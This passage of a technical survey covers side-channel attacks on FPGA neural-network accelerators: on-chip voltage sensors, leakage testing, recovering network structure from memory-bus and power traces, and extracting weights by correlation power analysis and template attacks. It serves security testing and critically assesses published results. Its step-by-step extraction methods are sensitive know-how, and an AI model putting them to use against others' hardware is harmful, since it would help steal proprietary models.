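The traditional method is to put a small resistor, called a shunt, in the supply line and measure the voltage across it with an oscilloscope. With a 0.25-ohm shunt, each extra milliamp adds 0.25 millivolts. Brosch and colleagues amplified this signal tenfold and sampled it at 625 MHz. They ran the FPGA at only 1 MHz, so each clock cycle had 625 samples.

Brosch and colleagues slowed the chip down because capacitors on the supply line spread each cycle's power consumption over the following cycles. Mousouliotis and Keramidas's accelerator runs at 300 MHz, where the same oscilloscope would take about two samples per cycle and the capacitors would blur them together. Brosch and colleagues also used the ChipWhisperer CW305, a board designed for side-channel research. According to Moini and colleagues, it lacks the capacitors that normally filter out voltage fluctuations.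 A camera's owner can add a shunt and remove capacitors, but may have no way to slow the clock. Results from a slowed chip on a research board are therefore close to the best an attacker could get.

An electromagnetic probe is a small antenna that picks up the fields produced by changing currents. The attacker doesn't have to cut the supply line to use one, and a fine probe close to the chip mostly records the circuits directly beneath it. But the attacker has to find the right spot and may have to remove the chip's packaging.

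### Sensors made from the FPGA's own logic

Someone who can load a circuit onto the FPGA can detect voltage dips without any instruments. Logic runs more slowly at a lower voltage, so the circuit can detect a dip by timing a signal. *An Inside Job* (Schellenberg, Gnad and colleagues, 2018) used such sensors to recover encryption keys from another circuit on the same chip, even though no signal wire connected the two.

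The simplest sensor is a ring oscillator, a loop of logic that keeps inverting its own signal. A counter records how many times the signal goes round in each clock cycle, and a lower count means a lower voltage. A time-to-digital converter (TDC) measures how far a signal travels along a line in a fixed time:

1. At a clock tick, the circuit sends a signal into an adjustable delay.
2. The signal then enters a carry chain, a row of fast logic elements that FPGAs provide for addition. In the version that Moini and colleagues tested, the chain has 256 taps, each connected to a flip-flop.
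3. At the next tick, all the flip-flops store their inputs at once. Those that the signal has passed store a 1 and the others a 0.
4. The number of 1s is the sensor's reading.

Suppose the clock ticks every 10 nanoseconds, the adjustable delay takes 6.8 nanoseconds, and each tap takes 25 picoseconds (thousandths of a nanosecond). The signal has 3.2 nanoseconds left for the chain, so it passes 128 taps. If a voltage dip slows all the logic by 1%, the delay takes 6.868 nanoseconds and each tap 25.25 picoseconds, and the reading falls to 124. With the same slowdown, a ring oscillator whose signal normally takes 1 nanosecond to go round would complete 9.9 turns per clock tick instead of 10, a difference that a single count might not register.

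**Calibration** keeps the reading near the middle of the chain. The sensor always reads 0 if the adjustable delay is too long for the signal to reach the taps, and always reads 256 if the delay is so short that the signal passes every tap. On the ChipWhisperer board, a coarse delay element adds about 300 picoseconds, or 12 taps, and a fine one adds 50 picoseconds, or two taps. A sensor that reads 144 when the chip is idle needs one more coarse element and two more fine ones to bring it to 128.

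The attacker can also calibrate the sensor by shifting the clock that triggers the flip-flops. Routing delay sensors, described in *RDS* (Spielmann, Glamočanin and Stojilović, 2023), use ordinary wiring instead of a carry chain and need a different calibration target. The attacker adjusts the delay until the readings vary as much as possible, as *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators* (Meyers, 2026) explains.

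The TDC is the better sensor for short dips. In tests by Moini and colleagues, its readings reached 99% correlation with a long-run average after three runs, while the ring oscillator's did not reach that level even after 1,000. On two ordinary development boards, the TDC detected the dip from a single burst of switching, but the ring oscillator missed it even when averaged over 500 runs. Amazon's F1 cloud service also doesn't support simple ring oscillators, though adding registers to the loop gets around this.

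Even a coarse TDC reading can be useful. In *Are Cloud FPGAs Really Vulnerable to Power Analysis Attacks?*, Glamočanin, Coulon and colleagues built a TDC on an F1 instance. Its readings took only five different values across all their traces, yet they recovered a 128-bit encryption key from 500,000 traces. This required correcting for the chip's taps, which don't respond in their physical order. Without the correction, the attack needed a million traces. They then repeated the attack 30 times, restarting the instance each time and possibly getting a different FPGA. They recovered the whole key in 42% of attempts, so one failed attempt on one chip is weak evidence that a design is safe.

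A tester who controls the accelerator can measure its voltage in much finer detail than an attacker can. Moini and colleagues replayed the same run 560 times, shifting the sensor's clock by about 18 picoseconds each time, and combined the readings into a record of how the voltage changed within each 10-nanosecond cycle. On-chip sensors are also the practical choice for a tester who rents an FPGA and can't attach a probe.

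| Method | Access needed | Resolution | Area covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscilloscope on the supply | An open device with a resistor in the supply line | 625 samples per cycle at 1 MHz, about two at 300 MHz | Whole chip |
| Electromagnetic probe | Close to the chip, sometimes with its packaging removed | Depends on the oscilloscope and probe | Mainly the circuits under the probe |
| Ring oscillator | Logic on the same FPGA | One reading per cycle, about 1 nanosecond per count | Strongest near the sensor |
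| Time-to-digital converter | Logic on the same FPGA | One reading per cycle, about 10–25 picoseconds per tap | Strongest near the sensor |

### Who can take the measurements

The owner of an edge device can use any of the external methods. An insider, such as the hospital employee in the earlier ultrasound example, may have only a short time with the device, so an electromagnetic probe suits them better than a shunt, which requires modifying the circuit. Horváth and colleagues also count the cloud provider as a possible attacker, since it has physical access to its customers' hardware.

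On-chip sensors make remote attacks possible. Companies often buy parts of an FPGA design from other firms, and a dishonest supplier could hide a sensor in one of those parts. This attack works even if the FPGA has only one user. Schellenberg and colleagues warned about such hidden circuits, which are hard to detect because they have no signal connection to their target.

Most research on remote attacks instead assumes a multi-tenant FPGA, where the attacker rents space next to the victim's circuit. Amazon doesn't currently offer this. Etim, Erol and Szefer (2026), in *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*, acknowledge that Amazon's F1 and its successor, F2, give each FPGA to one tenant at a time. Amazon's developer guide is consistent with this. It describes each F2 chip as divided between Amazon's management logic and the customer's design. In their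 F1 experiment, Glamočanin and colleagues put the sensor and its target in the same design, so they showed that the sensor works on cloud hardware, but not that a stranger could place one beside a victim's circuit.

Etim and colleagues reply that the risks are worth studying now because researchers have already built systems for sharing FPGAs and cloud providers are exploring the idea to make better use of their chips. That is a good reason to do the research, but it doesn't make the attack a current threat to Amazon's customers. Schellenberg and colleagues warned about shared FPGAs in 2018, and Amazon's second generation still doesn't share them. An attack by a co-tenant is therefore mostly a research scenario, except where a company shares its own FPGAs among several users.

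Leakage between separate FPGAs is a more remote possibility. Moini and colleagues cite an experiment in which a circuit on one FPGA sent messages to a TDC on another through their common power supply. Different customers' FPGAs could also share a power supply, because AWS's *Amazon EC2 Dedicated Instances* states that different accounts may share a physical server by default. But the sending circuit in the experiment was designed to signal through its power use, and a neural network that wasn't would be much harder to read.

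### Signal, noise and parallel arithmetic

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares how much the power varies because of the value under attack with how much it varies for all other reasons:

```
SNR = variance of the signal / variance of the noise
```

Other arithmetic units working at the same time add to the noise. If every unit's power varies independently and by the same amount, the SNR for any one of eight units is 1/7, or 0.14. Mousouliotis and Keramidas's accelerator performs 512 multiplications in parallel, which would reduce the SNR to 1/511, or 0.002. Measurement noise lowers both figures. An attacker can overcome independent noise by recording more traces, and in this example 512 units would take about 70 times as many as eight.

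Brosch and colleagues studied a harder case for the attacker, in which all the units multiply the same input by different weights. Their power consumption then rises and falls together, so a wrong guess about one weight can match the total power better than the right one, however many traces the attacker collects. In simulations without measurement noise, the attacker could no longer tell the right guess from wrong ones at about 15 units, or about ten if the attack targeted the first multiplication. On a real FPGA, about 20,000 traces were enough to recover the weights from a single unit, but with eight or more units the attack failed even with 100,000 traces.

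They also express the limit as an SNR so that it can apply to other designs. Their simulations give an average SNR of 0.045, but they use about 0.02 when discussing the FPGA and later call that figure theoretical too. Neither number is reliable enough to be a pass mark.

The result also applies only to units that share an input. In some accelerators, neighbouring units process different inputs, so their noise is independent and more traces do help. Brosch and colleagues cite a successful attack on a grid of nine such units. A tester should therefore count the units that receive the same input at the same time, rather than rely on the total number of multipliers.

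A local electromagnetic probe can get around the limit if it isolates a few units. Brosch and colleagues estimate that it would have to isolate four or fewer on the FPGA they tested. Parallelism hides only individual weights. The start of a new layer or a bright area in an image affects many units at once, so it can still show up in the whole chip's power consumption.

### Testing for leakage

Calculating an SNR requires the tester to choose a particular value to look for. The Welch t-test is a more general check, because it only asks whether two groups of traces have different averages:

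1. Record one group of traces with the same image every time and another with random images. Switch between the groups at random, so that changes in temperature affect both equally.
2. At each point in time, calculate the mean m and standard deviation s of each group of n traces, and combine them:

```
t = (m1 − m2) / √( s1²/n1 + s2²/n2 )
```

3. Report a leak wherever t is above 4.5 or below −4.5, the usual threshold.

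Suppose the means differ by 0.02 and both standard deviations are 0.5. With 10,000 traces in each group, the denominator is 0.0071 and t is 2.8, so the device passes. With 40,000 traces in each group, the denominator is half as large and t is 5.7, so the same device fails. A pass with few traces is therefore weak evidence that a device does not leak.

The tester can work out in advance how many traces to record. For this leak, t reaches 4.5 on average at about 25,000 traces per group, but at that number the test would miss the leak half the time because of random variation. Detecting it with 95% probability takes about 47,000 traces per group. A report that an accelerator passed should state the number of traces and the smallest difference the test could reliably have found.

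Long traces cause the opposite problem, false positives. If there is no leak, t still crosses the threshold by chance at about one point in 150,000. A 19-millisecond run of SqueezeNet sampled at 625 MHz has about 12 million points, so around 80 would cross it by chance. The tester should repeat the measurement and count only the points that cross the threshold in the same direction both times.

The choice of groups determines what the test can detect. Comparing a fixed image with random ones shows whether the chip leaks its input. This matters if the images are private, but it doesn't show whether the weights leak. In one measurement by Brosch and colleagues, the loading of the next input was more visible than the result they were trying to observe. To test whether the weights leak, the tester should compare fixed weights with random ones, using the same set of images in both groups.

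A failed test also doesn't mean that an attacker can recover a weight. In the example above, the difference between the groups corresponds to an SNR of only 0.0004. The t-test can detect this difference with enough traces, but the SNR is at least 50 times lower than either limit that Brosch and colleagues give for their attack.

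## Recovering the network's structure from leakage

The survey by Horváth and colleagues found that attackers need a network's structure before they can recover its weights. To test a guess about one weight, they have to predict the running sums it affects, which means knowing the layer's size and which inputs the weight multiplies.

The structure is also useful by itself. Many products contain a standard network, and an attacker who identifies it may be able to download trained weights instead of extracting them. Knowing the structure also helps the attacker build a better surrogate model for evasion. *Stealing Neural Network Structure through Remote FPGA Side-channel Analysis* cites an experiment in which this raised the success rate of evasion attacks by more than 50%, even with a few layers wrong. The paper also cites an estimate of 5.4 trillion possible structures for VGG-16, which makes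 guessing impractical for a large network.

### Reading the memory bus

An accelerator that reuses one array for every layer usually keeps the weights in separate memory chips. It fetches each layer's data over a bus and writes the results back. Someone watching the bus can see which addresses the accelerator reads and writes, even if encryption hides the data itself.

In 2018, Hua, Zhang and Suh showed that this traffic can reveal a CNN's structure. They chose the inputs, recorded the memory accesses and timed the layers. The method works as follows:

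1. Find the layer boundaries. Each layer writes its outputs, called a feature map, and the next layer reads them. A read from an address that the accelerator has just written therefore marks a new layer.
2. Separate weights from feature maps. The accelerator writes feature maps during the run but only reads weights.
3. Count the addresses in each region to get its size.
4. Solve the layer equations, and keep only the combinations in which each layer's output fits the next layer's input.

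For a square filter of width F, stride S and padding P (the number of extra pixels added along each edge of the input), the equations are:

```
output width       =  (input width − F + 2P) / S + 1
number of weights  =  F × F × input channels × number of filters
```

Suppose a layer turns a 32 × 32 × 3 input into a 28 × 28 × 6 output at stride 1. The first equation becomes F = 5 + 2P, so the filters could be 5 × 5 without padding or 7 × 7 with a padding of 1. The 5 × 5 filters have 5 × 5 × 3 × 6 = 450 weights and the 7 × 7 filters have 882, so the attacker can tell which size the layer uses from the number of weights read from memory.

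The attacker may see only the total of 4,704 output values, which could also form a 14 × 14 × 24 feature map. But with 24 filters, the 450 weights would come to 6.25 per filter and channel, which isn't the square of a whole number, so the attacker can rule out this shape.

Pooling causes more trouble, because some accelerators pool a layer's results before writing them to memory. If the attacker sees a 14 × 14 × 6 output and 450 weights, the layer could be a stride-1 convolution followed by 2 × 2 pooling. It could also be a stride-2 convolution without pooling, since networks usually round the output width down. Timing can help distinguish the two, because the first takes 352,800 multiply-accumulates and the second only 88,200.

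Ambiguities like this multiply from layer to layer. Weerasena and Mishra (2023), in *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators*, report that the 2018 method left six possible structures for LeNet and 24 for AlexNet. An attacker can train all the candidates and keep the most accurate one.

The main obstacle is getting access to the bus. According to *AI Attacks AI*, by Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay, Hua and colleagues recorded the traffic with a hardware Trojan, a hidden circuit in the accelerator. The owner of a camera might instead be able to probe the wires between its chips. Neither approach reveals much about a pipeline that stores all its weights on the FPGA, because only the input image and the final result cross the bus.

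### Counting transfers inside the chip

Weerasena and Mishra narrowed the candidates to one by counting transfers between the accelerator's on-chip buffer and its arithmetic units. Their targets, which they call "dataflow" accelerators, reuse an array to run one layer at a time, unlike the dataflow pipelines described in the first section. In one of the two types they attacked, each arithmetic unit loads a weight once and keeps it until it is no longer needed, so the number of weight reads equals the number of weights.

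They demonstrate the method on AlexNet's second convolutional layer, running on an array with four rows of 12 units:

1. The array reads 614,400 weights. The layer has 96 input channels, so F² times the number of filters is 6,400. Nine filter widths above 1 fit, from 2 (with 1,600 filters) to 80 (with one filter).
2. In the first cycle, each row uses ten of its 12 units. The array loads only whole filter rows when they fit, which rules out widths of 4 and 8.
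3. In the second cycle, each row reads only two new inputs, because neighbouring units pass on the rest. This implies a stride of 1 for a width of 5, a stride of 2 for widths of 10 or more, and an impossible fraction for a width of 2.
4. The pattern of reads shows that the output is 27 values wide. Only a width of 5 then gives a whole number for the padding, which is 2.

The layer must therefore have 256 5 × 5 filters, which is correct. The attacker needs the totals and cycle-by-cycle counts for only the first 27 of about 11.2 million cycles.

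This method found the exact structure of LeNet, AlexNet, VGG-16 and the object detector YOLOv2 on six simulated accelerators. It also worked on two small ones on a real FPGA, but Weerasena and Mishra had built the counters into that design themselves. They knew how the array divides up its work, assumed that every hidden layer uses ReLU, and accepted the first pooling size that fitted. An outsider would need a Trojan, compromised firmware or probes on wires inside the chip, which is much harder than reading a bus between chips.

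### Finding layers in a power trace

A power trace contains no addresses, so the attacker has to infer a layer's settings from how long the layer runs and how its power use varies. Zhang and colleagues did this remotely, using 20 ring oscillators on the same FPGA as the network. They did not control the network's inputs. They used a ZedBoard in place of a shared cloud FPGA.

Before each layer, the FPGA waits for the processor to send settings and weights, and its power use drops. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise these pauses. It labelled only 61.8% of individual samples correctly, but a majority vote over 300 neighbouring samples raised this to 96.6%. They summarised each segment with 28 statistics, such as its trend and total energy. One classifier used these statistics to identify the type of layer, and others used them to estimate its settings, including the filter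 size, number of filters and stride.

Zhang and colleagues trained the classifiers on 30 variants of AlexNet. The reported accuracy was 91.4% for AlexNet, 94.5% for VGG-16 and 100% for a network with five fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. These percentages count layer types as well as settings. The AlexNet sequence has 11 layer types and 24 settings, and three of the recovered settings are wrong, so only 87.5% of the settings were right. They describe the accuracy as an average over 20 traces, but it matches the accuracy of the best sequence, the one they print, so a typical run may have been worse.

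A few wrong settings can lower the recovered network's accuracy. The original AlexNet reached 31% accuracy and the recovered version 24% when both were trained on the same 200-class image set. Noise from other circuits also makes recovery harder. With an unrelated program running on the board, accuracy in finding the pauses fell from 96.6% to 89.4%.

In *Remote Power Attacks on the Versatile Tensor Accelerator in Multi-Tenant FPGAs*, Tian, Moini and colleagues attacked an accelerator that works more like a processor. It runs groups of instructions that load data, multiply matrices, do other arithmetic and store results. One layer can take several groups, and some instructions overlap, so the power trace doesn't divide neatly into layers.

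Using a TDC, Tian and colleagues found that the shape of the trace reveals the size of a matrix multiplication. The spacing between dips grows with the number of output channels, the number of peaks depends on the number of input channels, and the depth of the dips depends mostly on the batch size. Traces from ResNet-18 and MobileNet also looked clearly different, so an attacker could identify either network by comparing its trace with stored examples. These results show that the accelerator leaks the network's structure, but Tian and colleagues give no overall accuracy, so it is unclear how often an attacker would recover that structure correctly. Capturing all of ResNet-18 would also take 15,350 runs, because they averaged 50 traces for each instruction group and the network has 307 groups.

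### NVDLA and encrypted designs

NVDLA is NVIDIA's open-source neural network accelerator. Gupta and colleagues put its smallest version on an FPGA research board and measured its power consumption with an oscilloscope. An amplifier and two filters removed much of the noise from the Linux system on the same chip.

This version of NVDLA computes up to eight filters at once, which helps the attacker count them. A layer with 20 filters runs in batches of eight, eight and four, so its pattern appears three times in the trace. Power use rises with the number of active filters, so the attacker can tell from the height of the last repetition that it covers four filters. Larger filters take more steps, which makes the individual peaks in the trace wider.

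Gupta and colleagues trained 28 small networks, used traces from some of them to train classifiers, and tested the classifiers on 100 traces from the first convolutional and pooling layers of LeNet. The classifiers correctly identified the filter size and the number of filters running in parallel in every trace, the type of pooling in 95% of traces, and the pooling size in 99%. The paper also lists stride and padding as recoverable, but supports this with visible differences between traces instead of a measured accuracy.

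NVDLA's design is public, but some suppliers encrypt theirs so that customers can't inspect the circuit. Gongye, Luo and colleagues attacked one encrypted design, AMD-Xilinx's DPU, through its electromagnetic emissions. Lomet, Salvador and colleagues (2025) report in *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters* that the attack recovered how the DPU divides its input, how many channels and pixels it processes in parallel, and which hardware handles each channel. Horváth and colleagues report that it also recovered layer types, filter sizes and 8-bit weights. Encrypting the design therefore doesn't stop the running circuit from leaking.

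### Recovering the folding

In a pipeline, the attacker also needs to know how many arithmetic units each layer has. Folding makes a small number of units take turns at a layer's work, which saves space but takes longer. In designs made with the FINN tool, the designer chooses the number of processing elements, each of which computes one neuron (one output) at a time, and the number of lanes, which sets how many inputs each element handles per cycle. For a fully connected layer:

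```
cycles = (neurons / processing elements) × (inputs per neuron / lanes)
```

A layer with 64 neurons and 64 inputs takes 4 × 4 = 16 cycles with 16 elements and 16 lanes, or 8 × 8 = 64 cycles with eight of each. Folding can mislead an attacker trying to count neurons, because a 64-neuron layer with 16 elements computes 16 neurons at a time, as an unfolded 16-neuron layer does.

Meyers measured this effect by training classifiers on one board and testing them on another, the target. A classifier trained on unfolded layers counted their neurons perfectly but was right for only 44% of folded layers on the target board. Meyers therefore recovered the folding first. A classifier trained on networks with 20 and 64 neurons per layer identified the folding with 99–100% accuracy on the target board, even for a network with 32 neurons per layer. The layer boundaries came from extra signals inside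 the accelerator, so this test didn't cover the whole attack.

Lomet and colleagues recovered the folding and the number of bits per weight. They built eight versions of a five-layer CNN, with four degrees of folding and either 4-bit or 6-bit weights, and recorded 800 TDC traces from each. They discarded the start of each trace, when the pipeline was still filling, and kept a stretch in which every layer was processing a different image. They then used principal component analysis to reduce the 129,000 samples in each trace to at most 50 numbers, which they passed to simple classifiers.

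The paper's abstract gives an accuracy of over 95% in 337 milliseconds, and full recovery in 421 milliseconds by averaging four traces. Its detailed results pair the times and accuracies differently:

| Classifier | Traces averaged | Computing time | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 1 | 337 ms | 91.84% |
| Nearest neighbours | 4 | 703 ms | 96.78% |
| Random forest | 1 | 421 ms | 96.70% |
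| Random forest | 4 | 790 ms | 99.96% |

These times do not include recording the traces. The difference in speed hardly matters, because the settings stay the same until the owner loads a new bitstream.

A more serious limitation is that the attacker already knows the network and has only eight versions to choose from. Within each version, every layer has the same folding, although FINN lets the designer set it separately for each layer. With four choices for each of five layers, there would be 1,024 possible foldings, and collecting 800 traces from each would require 819,200 in total.

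### Targets that are not on the list

Most of these power attacks are limited by their use of a classifier, which always returns one of the answers it was trained on, even if the correct answer isn't among them.

| Attack | What the attacker measures | Networks tested | Result for an unfamiliar target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | Memory bus | LeNet and AlexNet, among others | Still gives candidates if the layers fit the equations |
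| Weerasena and Mishra | Transfers inside the chip | LeNet, AlexNet, VGG-16, YOLOv2 | Needs no list, but fails or misleads if filters aren't square |
| Zhang and colleagues | Voltage, with ring oscillators | AlexNet, VGG-16, a fully connected network | Handles new combinations of known settings, but mislabels new settings and misses branches |
| Tian and colleagues | Voltage, with a TDC | ResNet-18, MobileNet | No matching trace, only approximate layer sizes |
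| Gupta and colleagues | Power, with an oscilloscope | LeNet | Labels every filter 3 × 3, 5 × 5 or 7 × 7 |
| Meyers | Voltage, with TDCs | Four fully connected networks and a CNN | Handles new layer sizes, but accuracy falls to 36% on a CNN after training only on fully connected networks |
| Lomet and colleagues | Voltage, with a TDC | One CNN in eight versions | Returns one of the known settings |

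Gupta and colleagues write that their techniques apply directly to AlexNet and SqueezeNet, but their classifier can't return the size of AlexNet's 11 × 11 filters or SqueezeNet's many 1 × 1 filters. The attacker would first have to record traces for these sizes and retrain the classifier.

Horváth and colleagues argue that using lists is justified because most deployed networks follow common designs. This is reasonable for a product built on a public network, but less convincing for a company's own design, which is the most valuable to steal and the least likely to be on the list.

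They also tested the common assumption that filters are square. On a commercial FPGA accelerator, a 1 × 4 filter and a 2 × 2 filter produced very similar electromagnetic traces. On their 224 × 224 image, the two filters need 198,016 and 198,916 multiplications, a difference of less than half a percent. The slight timing difference was still visible, so an attacker who had recorded both shapes could tell them apart. An attacker who had recorded only square filters would probably mistake the 1 × 4 filter for a 2 × 2 one.

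An attacker can use the layer equations to find some of these errors, because a wrong filter size or stride often produces an output that doesn't fit the next layer. Horváth and colleagues describe a GPU attack by Maia and colleagues that adjusts all the estimated settings together to find the consistent structure closest to the original estimates. An attacker with a second device can also load the recovered structure onto it and compare the new trace with the victim's.

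A tester should include at least one network with settings that the classifiers have never seen, and check whether the attack reports a poor match or returns a wrong structure with high confidence. The tester should also report how often the attack recovers the whole structure correctly. If an attack gets each of 24 settings right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it recovers all of them in 29% of attempts.

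## Recovering the weights from leakage

Once attackers know a network's structure, they can try to recover its weights. The usual method is correlation power analysis (CPA), which cryptographers developed to recover encryption keys. The attacker guesses a weight, predicts how the chip's power use would vary if the guess were right, and compares the prediction with recorded power traces. In 2024, Horváth and colleagues found that every published attack on weights used this method or a close variant.

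CPA usually recovers one weight at a time, in the order the accelerator uses them, which keeps the search small. Three 8-bit weights have 16.8 million possible combinations, but recovering them one after another requires testing only 3 × 256 = 768 candidates.

### Testing guesses against the traces

The attack targets the register that holds the running sum of a convolution or a fully connected layer:

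1. Send the network random inputs and record a trace for each one.
2. Choose a possible value for the weight. For every input, calculate the running sum before and after the addition, and count the bits that flip.
3. Calculate the correlation between these counts and the power measured at the moment of the addition.
4. Do the same for the other 255 values, and keep the one with the strongest correlation, positive or negative.

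The correlation for a guess w is:

```
ρ(w) = Σn (Pn − P̄)(Hn,w − H̄w) / √( Σn (Pn − P̄)² · Σn (Hn,w − H̄w)² )
```

Here Pn is the power measured for input n, Hn,w is the predicted number of flips, and the bars mark averages over all inputs. A correlation of 1 means the power rises and falls exactly as predicted, and 0 means no linear relationship.

In the following example, the correct weight is 3 and the register starts at zero. The circuit draws about 10 units of power plus one for each bit that flips, with a little noise.

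| Input | Measured power | Flips if w = 3 | Flips if w = 5 | Flips if w = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 11.8 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 14.2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 7 | 12.9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Correlation | | 0.99 | −0.11 | 0.99 |

The attacker can reject 5, but 6 fits as well as the correct answer. More traces with positive inputs wouldn't help, because the two predictions are identical.

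If the attacker recovers the first weight correctly, they can calculate the running sum after the first addition for every input. The second weight is then the only unknown in the second addition. After recovering a whole layer, the attacker calculates its outputs, which are the inputs to the next layer. A wrong weight can therefore cause errors in later guesses.

An attacker can recover every weight from the same traces, provided each trace covers the whole run. Each run of SqueezeNet produces about 12 million samples, so 20,000 traces take up about 240 gigabytes at one byte per sample.

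### Weights that differ by a factor of two

Doubling a positive number shifts its binary digits one place to the left and adds a zero, so the number of 1 bits stays the same. With an input of 5, four different weights look alike:

| Weight | Product | In binary | 1 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 55 | 000110111 | 5 |
| 22 | 110 | 001101110 | 5 |
| 44 | 220 | 011011100 | 5 |
| 88 | 440 | 110111000 | 5 |

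The first weight of every sum is hard to identify because the register starts at zero, so the number of flips equals the number of 1 bits in the product. Doubling the weight can leave that number unchanged. Negative inputs give the candidate weights different counts, but each doubling changes the count by only one bit, which is easy to lose in noise.

Yoshida, Shiozaki and colleagues ran into this problem on an FPGA in *Model Reverse-Engineering Attack against Systolic-Array-Based DNN Accelerator Using Correlation Power Analysis* (2021). They built two systolic arrays, which are grids of arithmetic units that pass data to their neighbours. Each had nine units, 8-bit weights and an 18-bit register for the running sum. In the first, called a wavefront array, every unit keeps its own running sum while inputs and weights move past. In the second, modelled on Google's tensor processing unit (TPU),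 every unit keeps its weight and passes on the running sum.

Both arrays hold nine weights in three columns and use each column for three sums, so the attacker gets three attempts at every column. With 20,000 traces from the wavefront array, ordinary CPA recovered the correct weights in seven of the nine sums. With 50,000 traces from the TPU-style array, it succeeded in five. Most of the wrong answers were about half the correct values. For example, one attack on a column holding the weights 22, 46 and 73 returned 11, 23 and 36.

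Their solution, which they call chain CPA, postpones the decision about the first weight:

1. Keep the few best candidates for the first weight, such as 11, 22, 44 and 88.
2. For each one, find the second weight that fits best, then the third.
3. Choose the chain with the highest correlation at the last addition.

With four candidates for the first weight, this takes 256 + 4 × 256 × 2 = 2,304 guesses for three weights. Later additions help because the register no longer starts at zero, so a second weight of 46 and one of 92 give different numbers of flips when added to the same sum. The table follows the correct chain and its half-sized rival through one set of inputs:

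| Input | Correct weight | Running sum | Flips | Rival weight | Running sum | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22 | 110 | 5 | 11 | 55 | 5 |
| 3 | 46 | 248 | 4 | 23 | 124 | 4 |
| 5 | 73 | 613 | 6 | 36 | 304 | 4 |

The first two steps match because 11 and 23 are half of 22 and 46. Half of 73 is 36.5, which isn't a whole number, so the rival chain now gives a different prediction. A rival weight of 37 would also give four flips here.

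Chain CPA recovered all nine weights on the wavefront array. On the TPU-style array it recovered six uniquely and narrowed the other three to two candidates each. The correct values for those three were −92, −20 and −104, and the wrong candidates were −23, −5 and −26, exactly a quarter of each. Because all three correct weights are divisible by four, no later addition could rule out the wrong candidates the way one did for 73. Two of the three attacks on this column chose the wrong answer, so a majority vote would have failed. Ordinary CPA had found the right answer in one of those two cases.

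Yoshida and colleagues suggest loading the recovered weights onto a second device and comparing its outputs with the target's, which could settle such cases. They had not tested this and knew of no study that had. Where the correct weight is −73, their tables also give −72 in two places and 73 in a third, although they count all three attacks as successful. These values may be misprints.

The attacker can choose the inputs and knows the accelerator's design, the network's structure and any biases. The attack works even if the weights are encrypted in the device's memory, because the chip has to decrypt them before it multiplies.

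### Two weights at a time

Brosch and colleagues instead guessed the first two weights together and predicted the bit flips at the second addition, which takes 65,536 guesses. The attacker can then guess the remaining weights one at a time.

The method worked on a single arithmetic unit, but the correct pair had a correlation of about 0.79, only slightly above the best wrong pair's 0.77 or so. In simulations without noise, the values were 1 and about 0.2. The narrow gap helps explain why the attack needed about 20,000 traces even against one unit, and why it failed when eight units shared the same input.

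They also describe a limit of the attack by Gongye and colleagues on AMD-Xilinx's encrypted DPU accelerator. That attack recovered weights from the first two layers, but only for filters with one input channel and one output channel. With more channels, as in the first layer of a network for colour photographs, the attacker has to guess all the weights the accelerator uses simultaneously, or isolate single units with a local electromagnetic probe.

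### Binary weights over a remote sensor

Some networks for small chips are binarised, meaning every weight is +1 or −1, so the arithmetic unit only adds or subtracts each input. Binary weights are attractive targets because each has only two possible values. Horváth and colleagues list attacks on such networks that recovered 99.99% or 100% of the targeted weights.

In *High-Fidelity Model Extraction Attacks via Remote Power Monitors*, Dubey, Karabulut and colleagues attacked binary weights without physical access, using a time-to-digital converter on the same FPGA. They guessed three weights together, which gives only eight combinations, and predicted the flips in the running sum. The remote attack needed 25,000 sensor measurements to identify the correct combination, 62.5 times the 400 needed with an oscilloscope on the same board.

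This shows that the sensor can pick up weights, but two conditions made the attack much easier than a real one. The signal from one arithmetic unit was too weak, so Dubey and colleagues put 256 copies on the chip, all doing the same calculation. In a real accelerator, the other units would use different weights and add noise. The sensor also started at the same moment as the target, whereas a remote attacker would have to align the traces afterwards. The published result covers only the first three weights.

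They expect the attack to work with fewer copies and more measurements. If the signal grows in proportion to the number of copies and the noise stays the same, the number of measurements needed falls with the square of the number of copies. A single unit would then need about 25,000 × 256² = 1.6 billion measurements. This is a rough estimate, but it suggests that 25,000 is a poor guide to the number needed for a normal design.

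### Learning the leakage from a second device

CPA assumes that power rises in proportion to the number of flips or 1 bits. A template attack measures the relationship on a practice device instead. Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026), in *Guess My Weight*, used one to recover a 32-bit floating-point weight exactly:

1. Load random weights onto the practice device and record 50,000 traces, changing the weights every 100 traces.
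2. Group the traces by the number of 1 bits in the first product, which is known on this device.
3. For each group, calculate the average power at five moments in the trace. Also calculate how much the readings scatter around these averages. Together these numbers form the templates.
4. Record traces from the target. For every candidate weight, work out which group each trace should belong to and how likely the measured power is under that group's template.
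5. Multiply these likelihoods over all the traces, and choose the candidate with the highest total.

A 32-bit weight has over four billion possible values, so the attack narrows the search in stages. It first tests about 40,000 evenly spaced values, using only the leading bits of the product, then searches more finely around the six best. The last stage compares 22,550 exact values. The attack found the weight in 99 of 100 repetitions with 171 traces, and in all 100 with 263 or more.

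The factor-of-two problem returned in another form. A floating-point number has three parts: a sign, an exponent that sets the power of two, and a fraction that holds the remaining digits. Halving a weight changes only the product's exponent, so most of the product's bits stay the same. The six candidates left after the first stage were the correct value of 1.43, its half, quarter, eighth and sixteenth, and its negative. In one sequence of traces, the attack ranked 1/256 of the correct weight above the correct weight until it had 446 traces.

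The target was a microcontroller that performed each floating-point multiplication as a series of software instructions, which gives a much cleaner signal than hundreds of units working in parallel. Fillo and colleagues built their templates on the same board they attacked, so they didn't test whether the templates carry over to another board of the same model. They recovered only the first weight of the first layer, where the attacker chooses the input directly.

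### Extracting every layer in simulation

These experiments recovered between one weight and a few dozen, but even a small CNN has hundreds of thousands. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) tested whether CPA can extract a whole trained network. They gave the simulated attacker the exact number of bit flips at every addition, without noise, which no real attacker has. The attacker also knew the network's structure and the parameters of batch normalisation, a step that rescales a layer's outputs.

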